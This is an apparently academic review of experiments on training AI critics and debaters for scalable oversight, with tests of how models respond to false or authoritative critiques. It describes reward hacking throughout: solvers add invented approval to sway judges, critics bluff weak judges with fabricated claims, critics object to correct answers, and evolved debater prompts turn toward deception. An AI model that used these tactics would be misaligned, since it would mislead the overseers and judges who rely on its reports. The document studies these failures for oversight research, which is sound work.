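A critic's verdict may have little to do with the improvement that follows it. Xi and colleagues tested their critics with an unfamiliar solver, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained to reason at length. They used TheoremQA, a set of questions that apply theorems from mathematics, physics, engineering and finance. The solver alone got 21.63% right. With the CTRL critic, it got 29.00% right after revision, although only 21.25% of the critic's verdicts were correct.

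A critic that approved every answer would have had a verdict accuracy of 21.63%, so this one probably approved nearly all of them. The solver improved anyway, presumably because it reconsidered its answers. With a different solver, Qwen2.5-72B, verdict accuracy again nearly matched the share of correct first answers (21.13% and 21.38%, respectively), but revision barely helped. An overseer who trusted such a critic would have accepted many answers, nearly four fifths of them wrong.

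### Starting from accuracy

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, found that a critic's verdicts can be accurate even when its critiques are poor. They first trained a critic by imitation on critiques with correct verdicts and tested it on AIME 2025, an American high-school mathematics competition. Verdict accuracy rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the solver's accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. In the critiques, they found correct verdicts based on flawed or superficial reasoning, and suggestions that were vague or merely restated the problem.

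Their reinforcement learning gives the critic a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. Only when the critic correctly calls the first answer wrong does it also receive the share of eight revisions that are correct. A false alarm therefore gets no reward. With the 40% repair rate used above, the critic should call an answer wrong when the chance of error exceeds 1 / 2.4, or about 42%, to maximize its expected reward. This threshold is the same however often the solver abandons correct answers after false criticism.

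Tang and colleagues also tested the effect term separately. Starting from the imitation-trained critic, they rewarded verdicts alone for 600 steps, which raised accuracy after revision from 15.0% to 18.5%. Another 300 steps of the same reward raised it to 19.6%, while 300 steps with the effect term added raised it to 21.2%. Most of the improvement thus came from rewarding verdicts, partly because their solver revises only the answers that the critic marks wrong, so better verdicts prevent needless revisions. With a stronger base model, the effect term added 1.2 points on the same competition and slightly lowered results on two other test sets.

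They also tested whether a reader could tell from a critique where the error was. ProcessBench is a set of mathematical solutions in which the critic must find the first wrong step. A separate model received the solution and the critique, but not the problem, and had to name the step that the critique identified as wrong. The untrained critic scored an F1 of 49.7% and the trained critic 68.0%, although its training used no labels for individual steps. Of the results in this group, this one comes closest to showing that a critique gives its reader a more accurate understanding of the answer.

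The reader was still a model, though, and the comparison does not separate the contributions of the effect reward and the verdict reward. The critic's average output also grew from about 500 tokens (word fragments) to about 3,500. A model can easily process that much text, but a person would have to read several pages for each answer.

Rewarding a critic for its verdicts can encourage overconfidence. *ProCrit* (2026) trains a critic for a system that detects sarcasm in posts combining images and text. The critic gives each answer a score s, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. It receives s − 1 if the answer is right and 1 − s if it is wrong, plus a reward when its feedback leads a frozen solver to a verified correction. The verdict reward has the same fault as the plain-distance penalty in the previous section. If the critic is 70% sure an answer is right, its expected verdict reward is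 0.4 × (s − 1), which is highest at s = 1. The critic therefore does best by claiming certainty, and an overseer could not tell its uncertain verdicts from its confident ones.

### Checking that the critique caused the improvement

Rewarding a critic for its verdicts does not stop it from getting credit for repairs it did not cause. Kim and colleagues measured how large this problem can be on writing tasks. Their solver's first drafts averaged 72.33 points. Revising without a critique added 0.97 points, and revising with critiques written for other drafts added 0.55. Critiques from a critic trained only on whether the revision improved added 2.11 points, nearly half of which could have come from a second attempt alone.

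Their own reward uses a judge model that reads the task, the draft, the critique and the revision together. The judge rates whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the solver acted on it, and whether that aspect of the draft improved. A critic trained on this rating added 2.78 points, compared with 1.90 for one trained on the judge's opinion of the critique alone. Judging the critique and its effect together therefore worked better than judging either separately, although the training used a judge model instead of the answer key throughout.

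*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) also trains a critic without an answer key. It rewards the critic based on how the solver's revisions compare with the solver's first answer in preference judgments. The critic can therefore gain reward by exploiting anything that the source of those preferences overlooks, a risk shared by critics trained to persuade a judge.

In on-policy critique distillation, a method from Jin and colleagues, a weak model criticizes a stronger one. To guard against unearned credit, a filter keeps a critique only if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct. The strong model then learns to answer as if it had seen the critiques that pass. The method never trains the critic with reinforcement learning, so the critic can't drift toward comments that work for the wrong reasons. The filter can only choose among comments that the weak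 model already writes.

On a test of instruction following, the strong model's average accuracy rose from 61.60% to a best of 68.74%. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.22% to a best of 42.67%, then fell to 39.26% by the last round of training.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether a critique that helps the solver fix one answer also helps with its other answers to the same question. For each science question, they chose a critique that had led the solver to correct a wrong answer and gave it to the solver with its other answers. They repeated this with critiques that had led the solver to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The share of questions with at least one correct answer among 16 final answers was 92.42% with the helpful critiques, 87.37% with randomly chosen critiques, 83.84% with no critique, and 83.33% with the harmful critiques.

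A comment that has repaired one answer thus tends to help with others, which is evidence that a comment's effect depends to some degree on its content. But that content may be about the question rather than the answer under review, and an overseer needs to know about the answer.

Jin and colleagues present the method as a way for weak supervisors to guide models whose work they cannot judge. But the filter checks whether the revised answer is correct, so someone has to supply that information.

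### What a solver can do with empty criticism

*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained the solver instead of the critic. The model answers a science question and then receives a message that disputes its answer, supports it, or asks it to check again. The messages are templates that contain nothing about the question, and their tone doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

The reward depends on whether the answer was correct before and after revision. It is 1 when a wrong answer becomes right, 0.6 when a right answer stays right, −0.1 when a wrong answer stays wrong, and −1 when a right answer becomes wrong. Keeping a right answer rather than spoiling it therefore raises the reward by 1.6, while repairing a wrong answer rather than leaving it wrong raises it by 1.1. Xi and colleagues' correction reward gives more weight to repairing wrong answers than to keeping right ones,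 with differences of 1 and 0.2.

When a 9-billion-parameter model was rewarded only for its final answer, it changed 3.89% of all answers from wrong to right after the message and 3.72% from right to wrong, so accuracy barely rose. With the reward for changes, those figures were 7.54% and 3.33%. They were 8.11% and 1.68% after Xu and colleagues adjusted the weights and concentrated training on the second answer. With these adjustments, accuracy rose from 46.57% before the message to 53.00% after it.

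The solver therefore gained more than six points from criticism that contained no information about its answers. A critic paired with this solver could earn much of an effect reward by sending the same template every time. The solver is also less likely to abandon a right answer when criticized, so false alarms reduce the critic's reward less, consistent with the formal argument.

Other results suggest that an effect reward fits the critic to the particular solver it was trained for. Kim and colleagues trained three critics for three different solvers and used each to help improve the same 8-billion-parameter model. The critic trained for that model raised its score by 3.63 points, and the one trained for a smaller model from another family raised it by 2.29. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) reports that a frozen critic becomes less useful as its solver improves, and proposes training the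 two together. These results are partly encouraging for an overseer, because much of what a critic learns transfers between solvers. But the reward keeps training the critic to supply whatever its current solver lacks, which the overseer may already know or have no use for.

### The claim that these critics serve scalable oversight

Xie and colleagues cite their GPT-4o results as evidence for scalable oversight, because a critic trained with a weaker solver helped a stronger one. On CodeContests, GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 20.61% to 23.03% with the trained critic. But on LiveCodeBench, it did better with the untrained critic (35.36%) than with the trained one (33.39%). Xi and colleagues call critics an effective method of oversight because critics improve the solver's accuracy.

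The claim is reasonable if oversight means getting better answers from a model. But scalable oversight also requires a person to decide whether to accept an answer, and none of these experiments measured whether critiques improved that decision. Only Kim and colleagues included a human evaluation, in which three university students compared finished pieces of writing. The students' preferences agreed with the automatic scores, but the students did not evaluate the critiques.

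Xi and colleagues had GPT-4o directly check 600 critiques that had repaired a wrong answer, using reference solutions. GPT-4o found the verdict correct in 96.2% of them and rated 93.3% as high quality. This suggests that repairs seldom follow from an invented fault. However, the sample left out every false alarm about a right answer and every error that the critic missed, and the critic had been trained on verdicts as well as effects. The same check on a critic trained on effects alone would give better evidence about effect rewards.

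The poor verdicts also don't show that these critics learned to persuade. The critics that Xi and colleagues trained on effects alone were too cautious or too ready to find fault, and the one that probably approved everything was facing an unfamiliar solver. These are failures of judgment, whereas a critic that had learned to persuade would choose claims because its reader tends to accept them, perhaps stating them more confidently or picking ones that are hard to check. The experiments did not measure whether critics did this. Because an answer key determines the reward, a critic also loses reward when it talks the solver out of a right answer, which isn't true when the reward is a judge's agreement.

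Adding a verdict reward is the best remedy so far, but it requires knowing whether the first answer was right. It also helps less on unfamiliar problems. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the solver, the Critique-RL critic's verdicts were 93.00% accurate on problems from MATH, which resembled its training data. On TheoremQA they were 51.13% accurate, below the 78% that calling every answer wrong would have scored.

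## Training experiments: critics rewarded for a judge model's verdict

Unlike most of the rewards in the previous section, a reward for a judge model's agreement needs no answer key, but a critic can also earn it by misleading the judge.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate questions about short stories. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, and the judge could read only the passages of the story that they quoted. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael says that the judge became significantly more accurate as the debaters grew stronger, and that no other arrangement they tested, including consultancy, had this effect. Because the experimenters assigned the sides, the experiment did not test whether training would lead a model to give better answers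 of its own.

### A solver and a critic in one model

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, lets the solver choose its answer. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgments supply the reward. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well.

One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both solver and critic, with different instructions for each role. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed frozen. Each debate over a math problem had four steps:

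1. The solver reasons privately, then writes a solution that the others can see.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads everything visible and decides whether the solver's final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward is one minus that share. With six votes for the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

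Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was the weaker model for most of the training.

The experiment compared debate with two other ways of training the solver. In the baseline, the judge read the solution without any critique. In the other, an answer key replaced the judge, which gives a rough upper limit on accuracy. Accuracy on validation problems peaked at 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the upper limit.

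The two-point gain is modest and rests on four debate runs and three baseline runs. The calculation that debate is almost certainly better also treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge makes it overconfident. The difference was larger after the peak, when the baseline's accuracy fell as training continued while accuracy with debate stayed close to its highest level. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so the practical advantage of a method that stays near its peak is larger than two points.

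The judge's reliability followed the same pattern. Kenton and colleagues measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is correct and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient fell steadily in the baseline while the solver's reward rose, but stayed stable for much longer with debate.

The baseline solver had learned to tailor its writing to the judge. It adopted an authoritative tone and added remarks in which the judge or an imagined critic approved its work. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by the time training was 30% complete. One problem asks in how many orders a secretary could type the letters that remain after lunch. The solver assumed that the last letter arrives after lunch and is typed first, so it got 128 instead of the correct answer, 704. It then added several paragraphs of invented approval, and the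 judge accepted the answer. In debate, the solver did not use the same tricks late in training, although it still took shortcuts.

These results do not establish that the critiques made the judge more accurate about any given solution. Each arrangement trained a different solver, and a judge has an easier job when the solver is not trying to fool it. A critic might protect the judge mainly by deterring the solver, which has less to gain from a trick that an opponent may expose. Kenton and colleagues say they lack a detailed explanation of why debate kept the judge stable.

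### What the critics learned to write

At its best, the trained critic made objections the judge could check. In one printed debate, a solver minimizing an expression assumed that a certain boundary value could be reached. The critic correctly replied that at this value a cubic equation has only one real root, while the problem requires three positive ones. Anyone who knows some algebra can confirm this. The judge did so over several pages and rejected the answer, although it never found the right one.

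In another debate, the solution to a logarithm problem was correct, but the critic claimed that the solver had made a decisive error in handling a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and correctly concluded that there was no error.

Late in training, the critic mostly used two approaches. It pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped, which convinced the judge, or it objected to ambiguous wording in the problem, which sometimes won a few of the eight votes. Even a true critique of the first kind can push the judge toward the wrong verdict, because the judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, and a solution with a missing step may still reach the right answer.

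In most runs, the critic had instructions to be an honest broker, confirm correct solutions, and never mislead the judge. It often conceded that a solution was correct early in training but rarely did so later, and it ended up behaving just like a critic instructed to present the strongest case against every solution.

This happens because the reward favors objecting even when the solution is correct. Suppose the judge would give a correct solution all eight votes. A critic that concedes earns 0, while one that raises a false objection earns 0.125 if it sways one vote and still earns 0 if it sways none. Once the critic objects to nearly every solution, the judge can learn almost nothing from the mere fact that it objected, as in the cheap-talk example.

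Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. This judge was easily swayed, and the critic relied mainly on bluffing. It made up statements and attributed them to the solver, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and used formatting for emphasis. Its valid criticisms were nearly all about mistakes in copying.

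This is closer to learned persuasion than anything in the experiments with answer keys, where the critics were mostly too cautious or too severe. Here the same reward produced different behavior depending on what the judge could detect, which fits the formal argument that false alarms earn more reward as the judge becomes less likely to catch them. But the evidence comes from a partly automated reading of transcripts, and Kenton and colleagues do not report how often critiques contained false claims.

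### Knowing the verdict and conveying it

In the main experiment, the critic's reward stopped improving fairly early. To find out whether the critic had reached the limit of its ability, Kenton and colleagues trained it separately against solutions from a frozen solver, this time using the answer key in two ways.

- In the first version, the critic acted as a judge. It earned its reward when its own assessment of the solution, for or against, was correct.
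- In the second version, the critic had to convince the frozen judge model. It earned its reward when that judge reached the correct verdict, which meant defending right answers as well as attacking wrong ones.

In the first version, the critic learned to classify solutions reasonably accurately, including solutions to validation problems. In the second, its reward rose only slowly. The two rewards measure different things, so the heights of the curves are not directly comparable. Still, although the model could learn to tell right from wrong solutions, it did not easily learn to bring the judge to the same conclusion.

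The second version of the reward looked best in the formal argument because the critic gains nothing by misleading the judge. Removing this conflict of interest did not solve the problem of communicating with the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have changed its first verdict too rarely, or that its verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from. The reward also provides little training signal on solutions the judge would assess correctly anyway, since the critic then gets the reward whatever it writes.

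An overseer therefore cannot infer much about a critic's knowledge from its success with a judge, since a critic may know the right verdict and fail to persuade, or persuade without knowing it. An overseer who accepts the critic's verdict without a critique has no way to notice when the critic is wrong, as Xi and colleagues' critic often was on unfamiliar problems. A critique helps by giving the overseer a reason that can be checked. The slow progress in the second version suggests that training on verdicts will not automatically produce such reasons. It is also unclear whether the critic's successes came from good reasons, because nobody analyzed these transcripts in detail.

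Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, also found that a reward for accuracy can be hard to learn from. They trained models in prover-estimator debate, a protocol designed to stop a dishonest debater from hiding an error inside a claim too hard to check. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks one to break down further, ideally one whose probability the estimator has badly misjudged. This repeats until a claim is simple enough for a trusted checker, here a stronger language model, to judge.

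Guan and Hou trained the estimator with the quadratic penalty described earlier. The prover's reward encouraged it to expose the estimator's errors and reach correct answers. The models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and the questions were about long passages. The estimator's penalty fluctuated throughout training without consistently improving, and its accuracy in the smallest model stayed around 60%. In a debate printed in the paper, the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability of about 50%, although it had access to the passage. The prover's smaller claims in that debate were mostly unrelated to the larger ones.

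Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that favor truth in theory may not be learnable through this kind of training. They argue that the failure is structural and not simply a matter of scale, but their results do not distinguish between these explanations. The prover they analyzed most closely hardly changed from the untrained model, so the experiment mainly shows what happens when a small model gets a noisy reward and learns almost nothing. It does not show provers learning to deceive. Guan and Hou say that the results do not refute the protocol, and they recommend making the checker's verdicts reliable before training anything else.

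### Better solvers with misleading critics

A critic can mislead the judge and still help train the solver. Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues with a similar setup, in which a solver and critic debated math problems in front of a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms, and the reward hacking grew worse.

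Debate improved the solver in both experiments, but its effect on the judge differed. Kenton and colleagues point to different starting conditions as a possible explanation. In the other experiment, the model could already solve most of the problems, and its developers limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens, perhaps to leave room for improvement. The DeepMind experiment used harder problems, more capable models, and strict word limits for the critic. Because so much differed at once, the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

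A solver can improve while the judge gets worse. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the solver's answers are right. Without a critic, the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts are correct 82% of the time. A harsh critic then persuades the judge to accept only 50% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are now correct 58% of the time, compared with 80% if it accepted everything. But a right answer is still 40 percentage points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, so the solver has the same incentive to be right.

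Training needs only this difference, whereas an overseer needs the verdict itself to be correct.

Google DeepMind's team accepts this distinction. In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their colleagues say they plan to keep only the solver's first response from the debate. They compare the critic to an attorney who argues a case as strongly as possible regardless of the facts, and they would regard the protocol as working correctly even if the critic lied.

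Another result from the main experiment supports their view. When Kenton and colleagues instructed the critic to lead the weakened judge to the wrong verdict, it invented errors throughout training and made the judge less reliable. The solver's accuracy still reached about the same peak as with an ordinary critic. They had also told the solver to give wrong answers in this run, but it learned to ignore that instruction because correct answers won more often.

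Too much misleading criticism can harm the solver's training. In preliminary experiments without word limits, the critic won on almost all problems, and according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues the solver's accuracy collapsed. This is likely because right answers earn little more than wrong ones when the judge rejects nearly everything. The harsh critic described above did not harm training because right answers still earned more.

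### Whether training the critic adds anything

If the critic's honesty matters so little to the solver, an untrained critic might work just as well. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), by Gould, Martin and colleagues. They imitated the effect of training, without changing any model's weights, by generating many responses and selecting the ones the judge scored highest. Selecting the best of ten critiques favors whatever persuades the judge, much as training would. Experimenters can also vary the strength of selection separately for solutions and critiques.

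The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was a smaller Qwen model. For each question, the group collected 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. This took about 52,500 model calls and roughly $500 per question, so the main experiments covered only 28 questions. These were programming tasks, formal proofs in the Lean language and visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI set.

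Without a critic, selecting programs that the judge rated highly lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this. Selecting the most effective critiques, rather than using unselected ones, made almost no difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks. The researchers caution that their method cannot detect small gains. Critic training might also matter more on harder questions, or once the solver has learned to beat an untrained critic.

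Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite from preliminary experiments: the critic has to train along with the solver. Debates against critics that did not learn gave results similar to the baseline or worse. The two findings may be compatible. Selection chooses among things a model already says, separately for each question, whereas a model in training can learn a trick that works on every question and that a fixed critic may not be able to counter.

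Results also differed between questions in ways the overall average doesn't show. Selecting critiques did help on five of the ten programming questions, mostly because the selected critiques contained a specific input on which the program gave the wrong answer. It did harm on one question, where even the strongest critiques contained no such input.

Arcadia Alignment includes one of the successes, in which a program is meant to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network, starting from the center. Two critiques test a center with two neighbors, for which the program gives 6. The weaker critique also calculates 6, and the judge puts the program's chance of being correct at 59%. The stronger critique gives 4 as the correct answer, and the judge's estimate drops to zero.

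The correct answer is 5. The first move reaches one neighbor. From there, each pair of moves has an even chance of reaching the other neighbor, which takes four more moves on average. The program does fail on this input, so the stronger critique's verdict was right, but its calculation was wrong. Selecting for the judge's reaction favored a critique that stated a definite contradiction, but didn't ensure that its numbers were right. The critique would help an overseer who worked out the case independently, but would mislead one who believed it without checking.

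### Persuasion and truth as separate objectives

The experiments above compare debate with no debate. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) kept the debate the same and changed only the reward. Two models argued for opposite answers to a question about a text, and a third judged them without seeing the text. The debaters' instructions evolved, while the models stayed fixed. The experiment began with 35 short instructions in seven categories, including logic, authority, emotional appeal and deception. Over 20 generations, a language model wrote variations on the more successful half of each category.

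Under the persuasion objective, an instruction succeeded when its debater won. Each debater argued for both the right and the wrong answer, and a win counted the same for either. Under the truth objective, a pair of instructions succeeded together when the judge chose the right answer.

Reedi and colleagues then compared accuracy on the questions used for selection with accuracy on new ones. The table gives the drop in accuracy on the new questions, in percentage points, for three sizes of model. Each cell gives the figure for persuasion first, then the one for truth.

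| Questions used for selection | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.27 / 11.67 | 1.52 / 3.33 | −7.11 / 2.59 |
| 5 | −2.77 / 4.67 | −1.92 / 0.00 | −2.27 / −6.00 |
| 10 | −1.08 / 4.75 | 0.04 / 2.45 | −0.71 / 2.33 |
| 100 | −0.37 / 0.22 | −0.29 / −1.90 | −0.41 / 2.77 |

Persuasion had the lower figure in ten of the twelve comparisons. Reedi and colleagues also report that persuasion often matched or exceeded the truth objective in accuracy on new questions. They argue that a debater who must convince a skeptical judge has to give reasons, and that this ability carries over to new questions, whereas optimizing for truth encourages memorization.

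The result is evidence against the idea that selecting for persuasion must make debates less truthful, but it is weaker evidence than the table may suggest. The biggest advantage, 13.94 points, comes from selection on three questions. With 100 questions, the three differences range from about half a point to three points, and one of them favors truth. A small loss on new questions is also partly built into the persuasion objective, which never uses the answer key and so has little opportunity to fit the answers to particular questions.

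Good generalization could come from better reasoning, from knowledge of the judge's weaknesses, or from both. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their data, they found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning correct mathematics. They suggest that a model judge makes similar errors on many questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to each one.

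The evolved instructions contain some evidence of the second. In a run with the smallest model and 100 questions, the logic category led for most of the 20 generations, but deception overtook it in the last two. A printed sample from the deception category began with plain instructions, such as to lie or invent data. By the end, all five instructions told the debater to present itself as a leading authority and claim that experts broadly agreed with it. Reedi and colleagues warn against using the persuasion objective alone because it can encourage deception, and propose combining it with truth.

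In debate, an equally persuasive opponent can answer such claims, but an overseer who reads a single critic sees no rebuttal. Reedi and colleagues define the judge's accuracy using debates between identical sides, so the side defending the truth is as skilled as the other.

### The costs of restraining the critic

The DeepMind experiment worked because it limited the length of critiques. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar accuracy, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate. The limit applies only to the visible critique, so the critic can still reason privately at any length. It also helps a human overseer by keeping critiques short, whereas Tang and colleagues' critic wrote long ones.

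Word limits hinder criticisms that need explaining. A critic can easily give a failing input in 100 words, but it may not be able to explain a subtle gap in a long proof. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limits prevent the critic from making detailed arguments that could help the judge. Word limits also remove only one way of influencing the judge, and the critic that successfully bluffed the weakened judge was subject to them too.

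Allowing the solver to reply to the critique helps most when the judge is weak. The weakened judge stayed more reliable when the solver could reply, and the solver came close to the accuracy it reached with the standard judge and no reply. In one printed case, the critic told the judge to look closely at a calculation but didn't name any fault. The solver explained why the calculation was right, and the judge correctly accepted the answer.

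Letting the solver reply to the critic brought no benefit in preliminary tests with the standard judge. Arcadia Alignment found that replies improved accuracy on programs and visual puzzles but reduced it on Lean proofs, where letting the solver think longer worked better than debate. Replies also give the solver a chance to persuade the judge. In the DeepMind experiment, solvers began to use emphatic formatting and accuse the critic of misconduct.

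A stronger judge deals with bluffing more directly. The standard judge in the DeepMind experiment checked the mathematics step by step, and the weakened one mostly did not. But a judge that can solve the problem alone needs a critic less. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) proposes that debate without training helps when the critic classifies answers more accurately than the judge. Strengthening the judge reduces that advantage, and scalable oversight assumes that the judge is the weaker party.

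Each of these measures makes misleading criticism harder to write or easier to catch, but none of them penalizes the critic more for a false objection that fails than for a concession. This matters little as long as developers discard the critiques after training. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest that models trained this way could sometimes hold full debates after deployment to catch undesirable behavior. Someone would then have to act on the critiques, and the critics trained so far learned to object to almost everything.

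## Tests of how models respond to wrong, empty and correct critiques

In the DeepMind experiment, the critic learned through training what the weakened judge would accept and bluffed it accordingly. Other researchers test for such weaknesses without training a model. They vary the critique and count how often the model reading it changes its answer or verdict. The results show which weaknesses a critic could exploit if it were rewarded for the effect of its critiques.

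### False critiques and abandoned answers

Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, gave solvers criticism from three kinds of unreliable critic. One used stock phrases with no reasons, one invented evidence, and one quoted real web pages. Some critics attacked every answer and others attacked only correct ones. The solvers had instructions to assess the criticism and revise only when warranted.

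Critiques made up only of stock phrases cut GPT-4o's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 96.5% to 76.0%. Critiques that cited invented studies cut it to 54.6%, but the reasoning model o4-mini fell only from 97.6% to 95.4% when given critiques of this kind. Qwen2.5-32B fell from 95.3% to 68.0% when it criticized its own answers with invented studies, and to 60.4% when GPT-4.1, a stronger model, wrote the critiques.

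To test solvers against a critic with real evidence, Ming and colleagues built WAFER-QA, a set of 1,282 questions. A web-searching agent looked for evidence supporting an answer that differed from the answer key, and a question stayed in the set only if three separate searches each found such evidence. With these critiques, most solvers' accuracy fell by more than 50%, and only o4-mini avoided a drop of that size.

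One WAFER-QA question asks which product can be made using petroleum as a raw material. The answer key lists plastic soda bottles, but the critique supports aluminum cans because a refinery turns crude oil into a form of coke that aluminum smelters need. That may well be true, but it answers a looser question. The critic has the same freedom as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who cannot lie but can choose what to investigate. The example also suggests that some of the abandoned answers were not plain mistakes, since a reasonable reader might see two defensible answers. But when Ming and colleagues invited solvers to give several answers or point out an ambiguity, they did so in at most 27% of cases.

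Attacking every answer can even improve accuracy. Gemma 3 12B correctly answered 32.6% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. After a critic attacked all its answers with invented evidence in a conversational style, it got 36.7% right. An effect reward would therefore be higher for this critic than for one that approved every answer. This is a real example of the critic in the formal argument that is rewarded for always saying "wrong", though the gain is only about eight questions and the same kind of attack in a scholarly style lowered accuracy to 30.5%. The questions are also multiple choice, so a solver that drops a wrong option has a fair chance of picking the right one.

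The number of rounds of criticism can also affect whether the final answer is correct. Over four rounds, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B often changed a correct answer to a wrong one and back, twice. A reward that compared the second revision with the first would credit the critic for fixing an error that its previous criticism had caused.

### The same critique in two tones

*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) kept the content of each critique constant and changed only the tone of its opening, which was polite or authoritative. Five models judged causal claims in short stories that each contained a trap, such as a hidden common cause, and then reconsidered their judgments after the critique. The table shows the total changes across the five models, with 226 cases per tone.

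| Tone | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 100 | 154 |
| Authoritative | 149 | 188 |

The authoritative tone added 49 harmful changes and 34 helpful ones. It contained no information about the answers, so it only made the models more willing to change them. A critic rewarded for correct revisions would do slightly better here with a polite tone, while one rewarded for getting the solver to change its answer would do better with an authoritative tone. The effect varied a lot between models. The share of right answers that GPT-3.5 changed to wrong ones rose by 14.8 percentage points, and it corrected no more of its wrong answers, while GPT-4o hardly reacted to tone.

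The scoring has a serious problem because the results depend on which model grades the answers. Across the five models, the original grader, GPT-4o, counted 93 more repaired answers than spoiled ones, but GPT-5.2 counted 32 more spoiled than repaired when it graded the same responses. Chang and Geng report the comparison of tones only under GPT-4o, so the exact figures of 49 and 34 are less trustworthy than the finding that tone alone changes answers.

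The result was reversed on grade-school math problems with a misleading hint from the user. Polite critiques turned 88 right answers wrong, while authoritative ones turned 32 wrong, and both corrected about the same number of wrong answers. Chang and Geng conclude that firmness helps in domains with clear rules. But the math critiques printed in the paper differ in more than tone. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculates that a house costs $9,500 more than the buyer's budget. The polite critique suggests that the hint of $11,403 might mean a setup fee is missing, and the model then adds an invented fee to reach that number. The false suggestion misled the model, and a stern critique could have included the same one.

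### Explanations that fit the answer

A judge model may be easier to sway than a solver, since it has no answer of its own to defend. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that judge answers to questions about images. They kept the image, question and answer the same and changed only the explanation. The explanations defended the answer, so the setting resembles consultancy more than criticism.

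Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of right ones. With an ordinary justification, they rejected 29.7% and 12.6%. Deliberately persuasive arguments lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.5 points, about the same as the 12.7-point drop with ordinary justifications. The judges became more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, with no clear change in how well they told them apart. Because they also accepted more right answers, their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so tracking accuracy alone would barely reveal the change.

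Two controls tested whether the judges would accept an answer because of any accompanying text. Generic text written like an explanation made them slightly more likely to reject answers. An explanation taken from a different question raised the share of correct answers they rejected by 30.7 percentage points. This suggests that an explanation persuaded the judges only if it was about the answer being judged, even though it did not have to be true.

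This seems to conflict with the finding that stock phrases affected GPT-4o's responses. The results may differ because the stock phrases contained a verdict without a reason, whereas the generic explanations contained neither. The tasks and models also differ.

Knowing the right answer only partly protected the judges from persuasive explanations. On a set of easier questions, they answered 93.2% correctly by themselves, but the explanations lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions in the main test, rejecting more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, although Luna was misled on a separate set of images. Cai and colleagues also told judges to decide conservatively, which helped on average. It raised Gemma 3 12B's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points but did not help one of the other judges.

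### Correct feedback that the solver does not use

Models that give in to false criticism also fail to act on true criticism. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave solver models the best feedback they could. They provided GPT-4.1 mini with the correct answer, and the full solution where one existed, and had it explain what was wrong with the solver's attempt without revealing the final answer. The solver then tried again, up to ten times.

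Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four attempts and then leveled off. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the accuracy of an ideal solver that used all the feedback. Even the best models ended 15–25% below that ideal on the AIME 2024 competition problems and 3–8% below it on GPQA. Most of the remaining errors came from solvers failing to use clear and accurate feedback, and fewer came from bad feedback. The researchers found no cause in the solver's confidence or its familiarity with the subject. Different models also got stuck on different questions.

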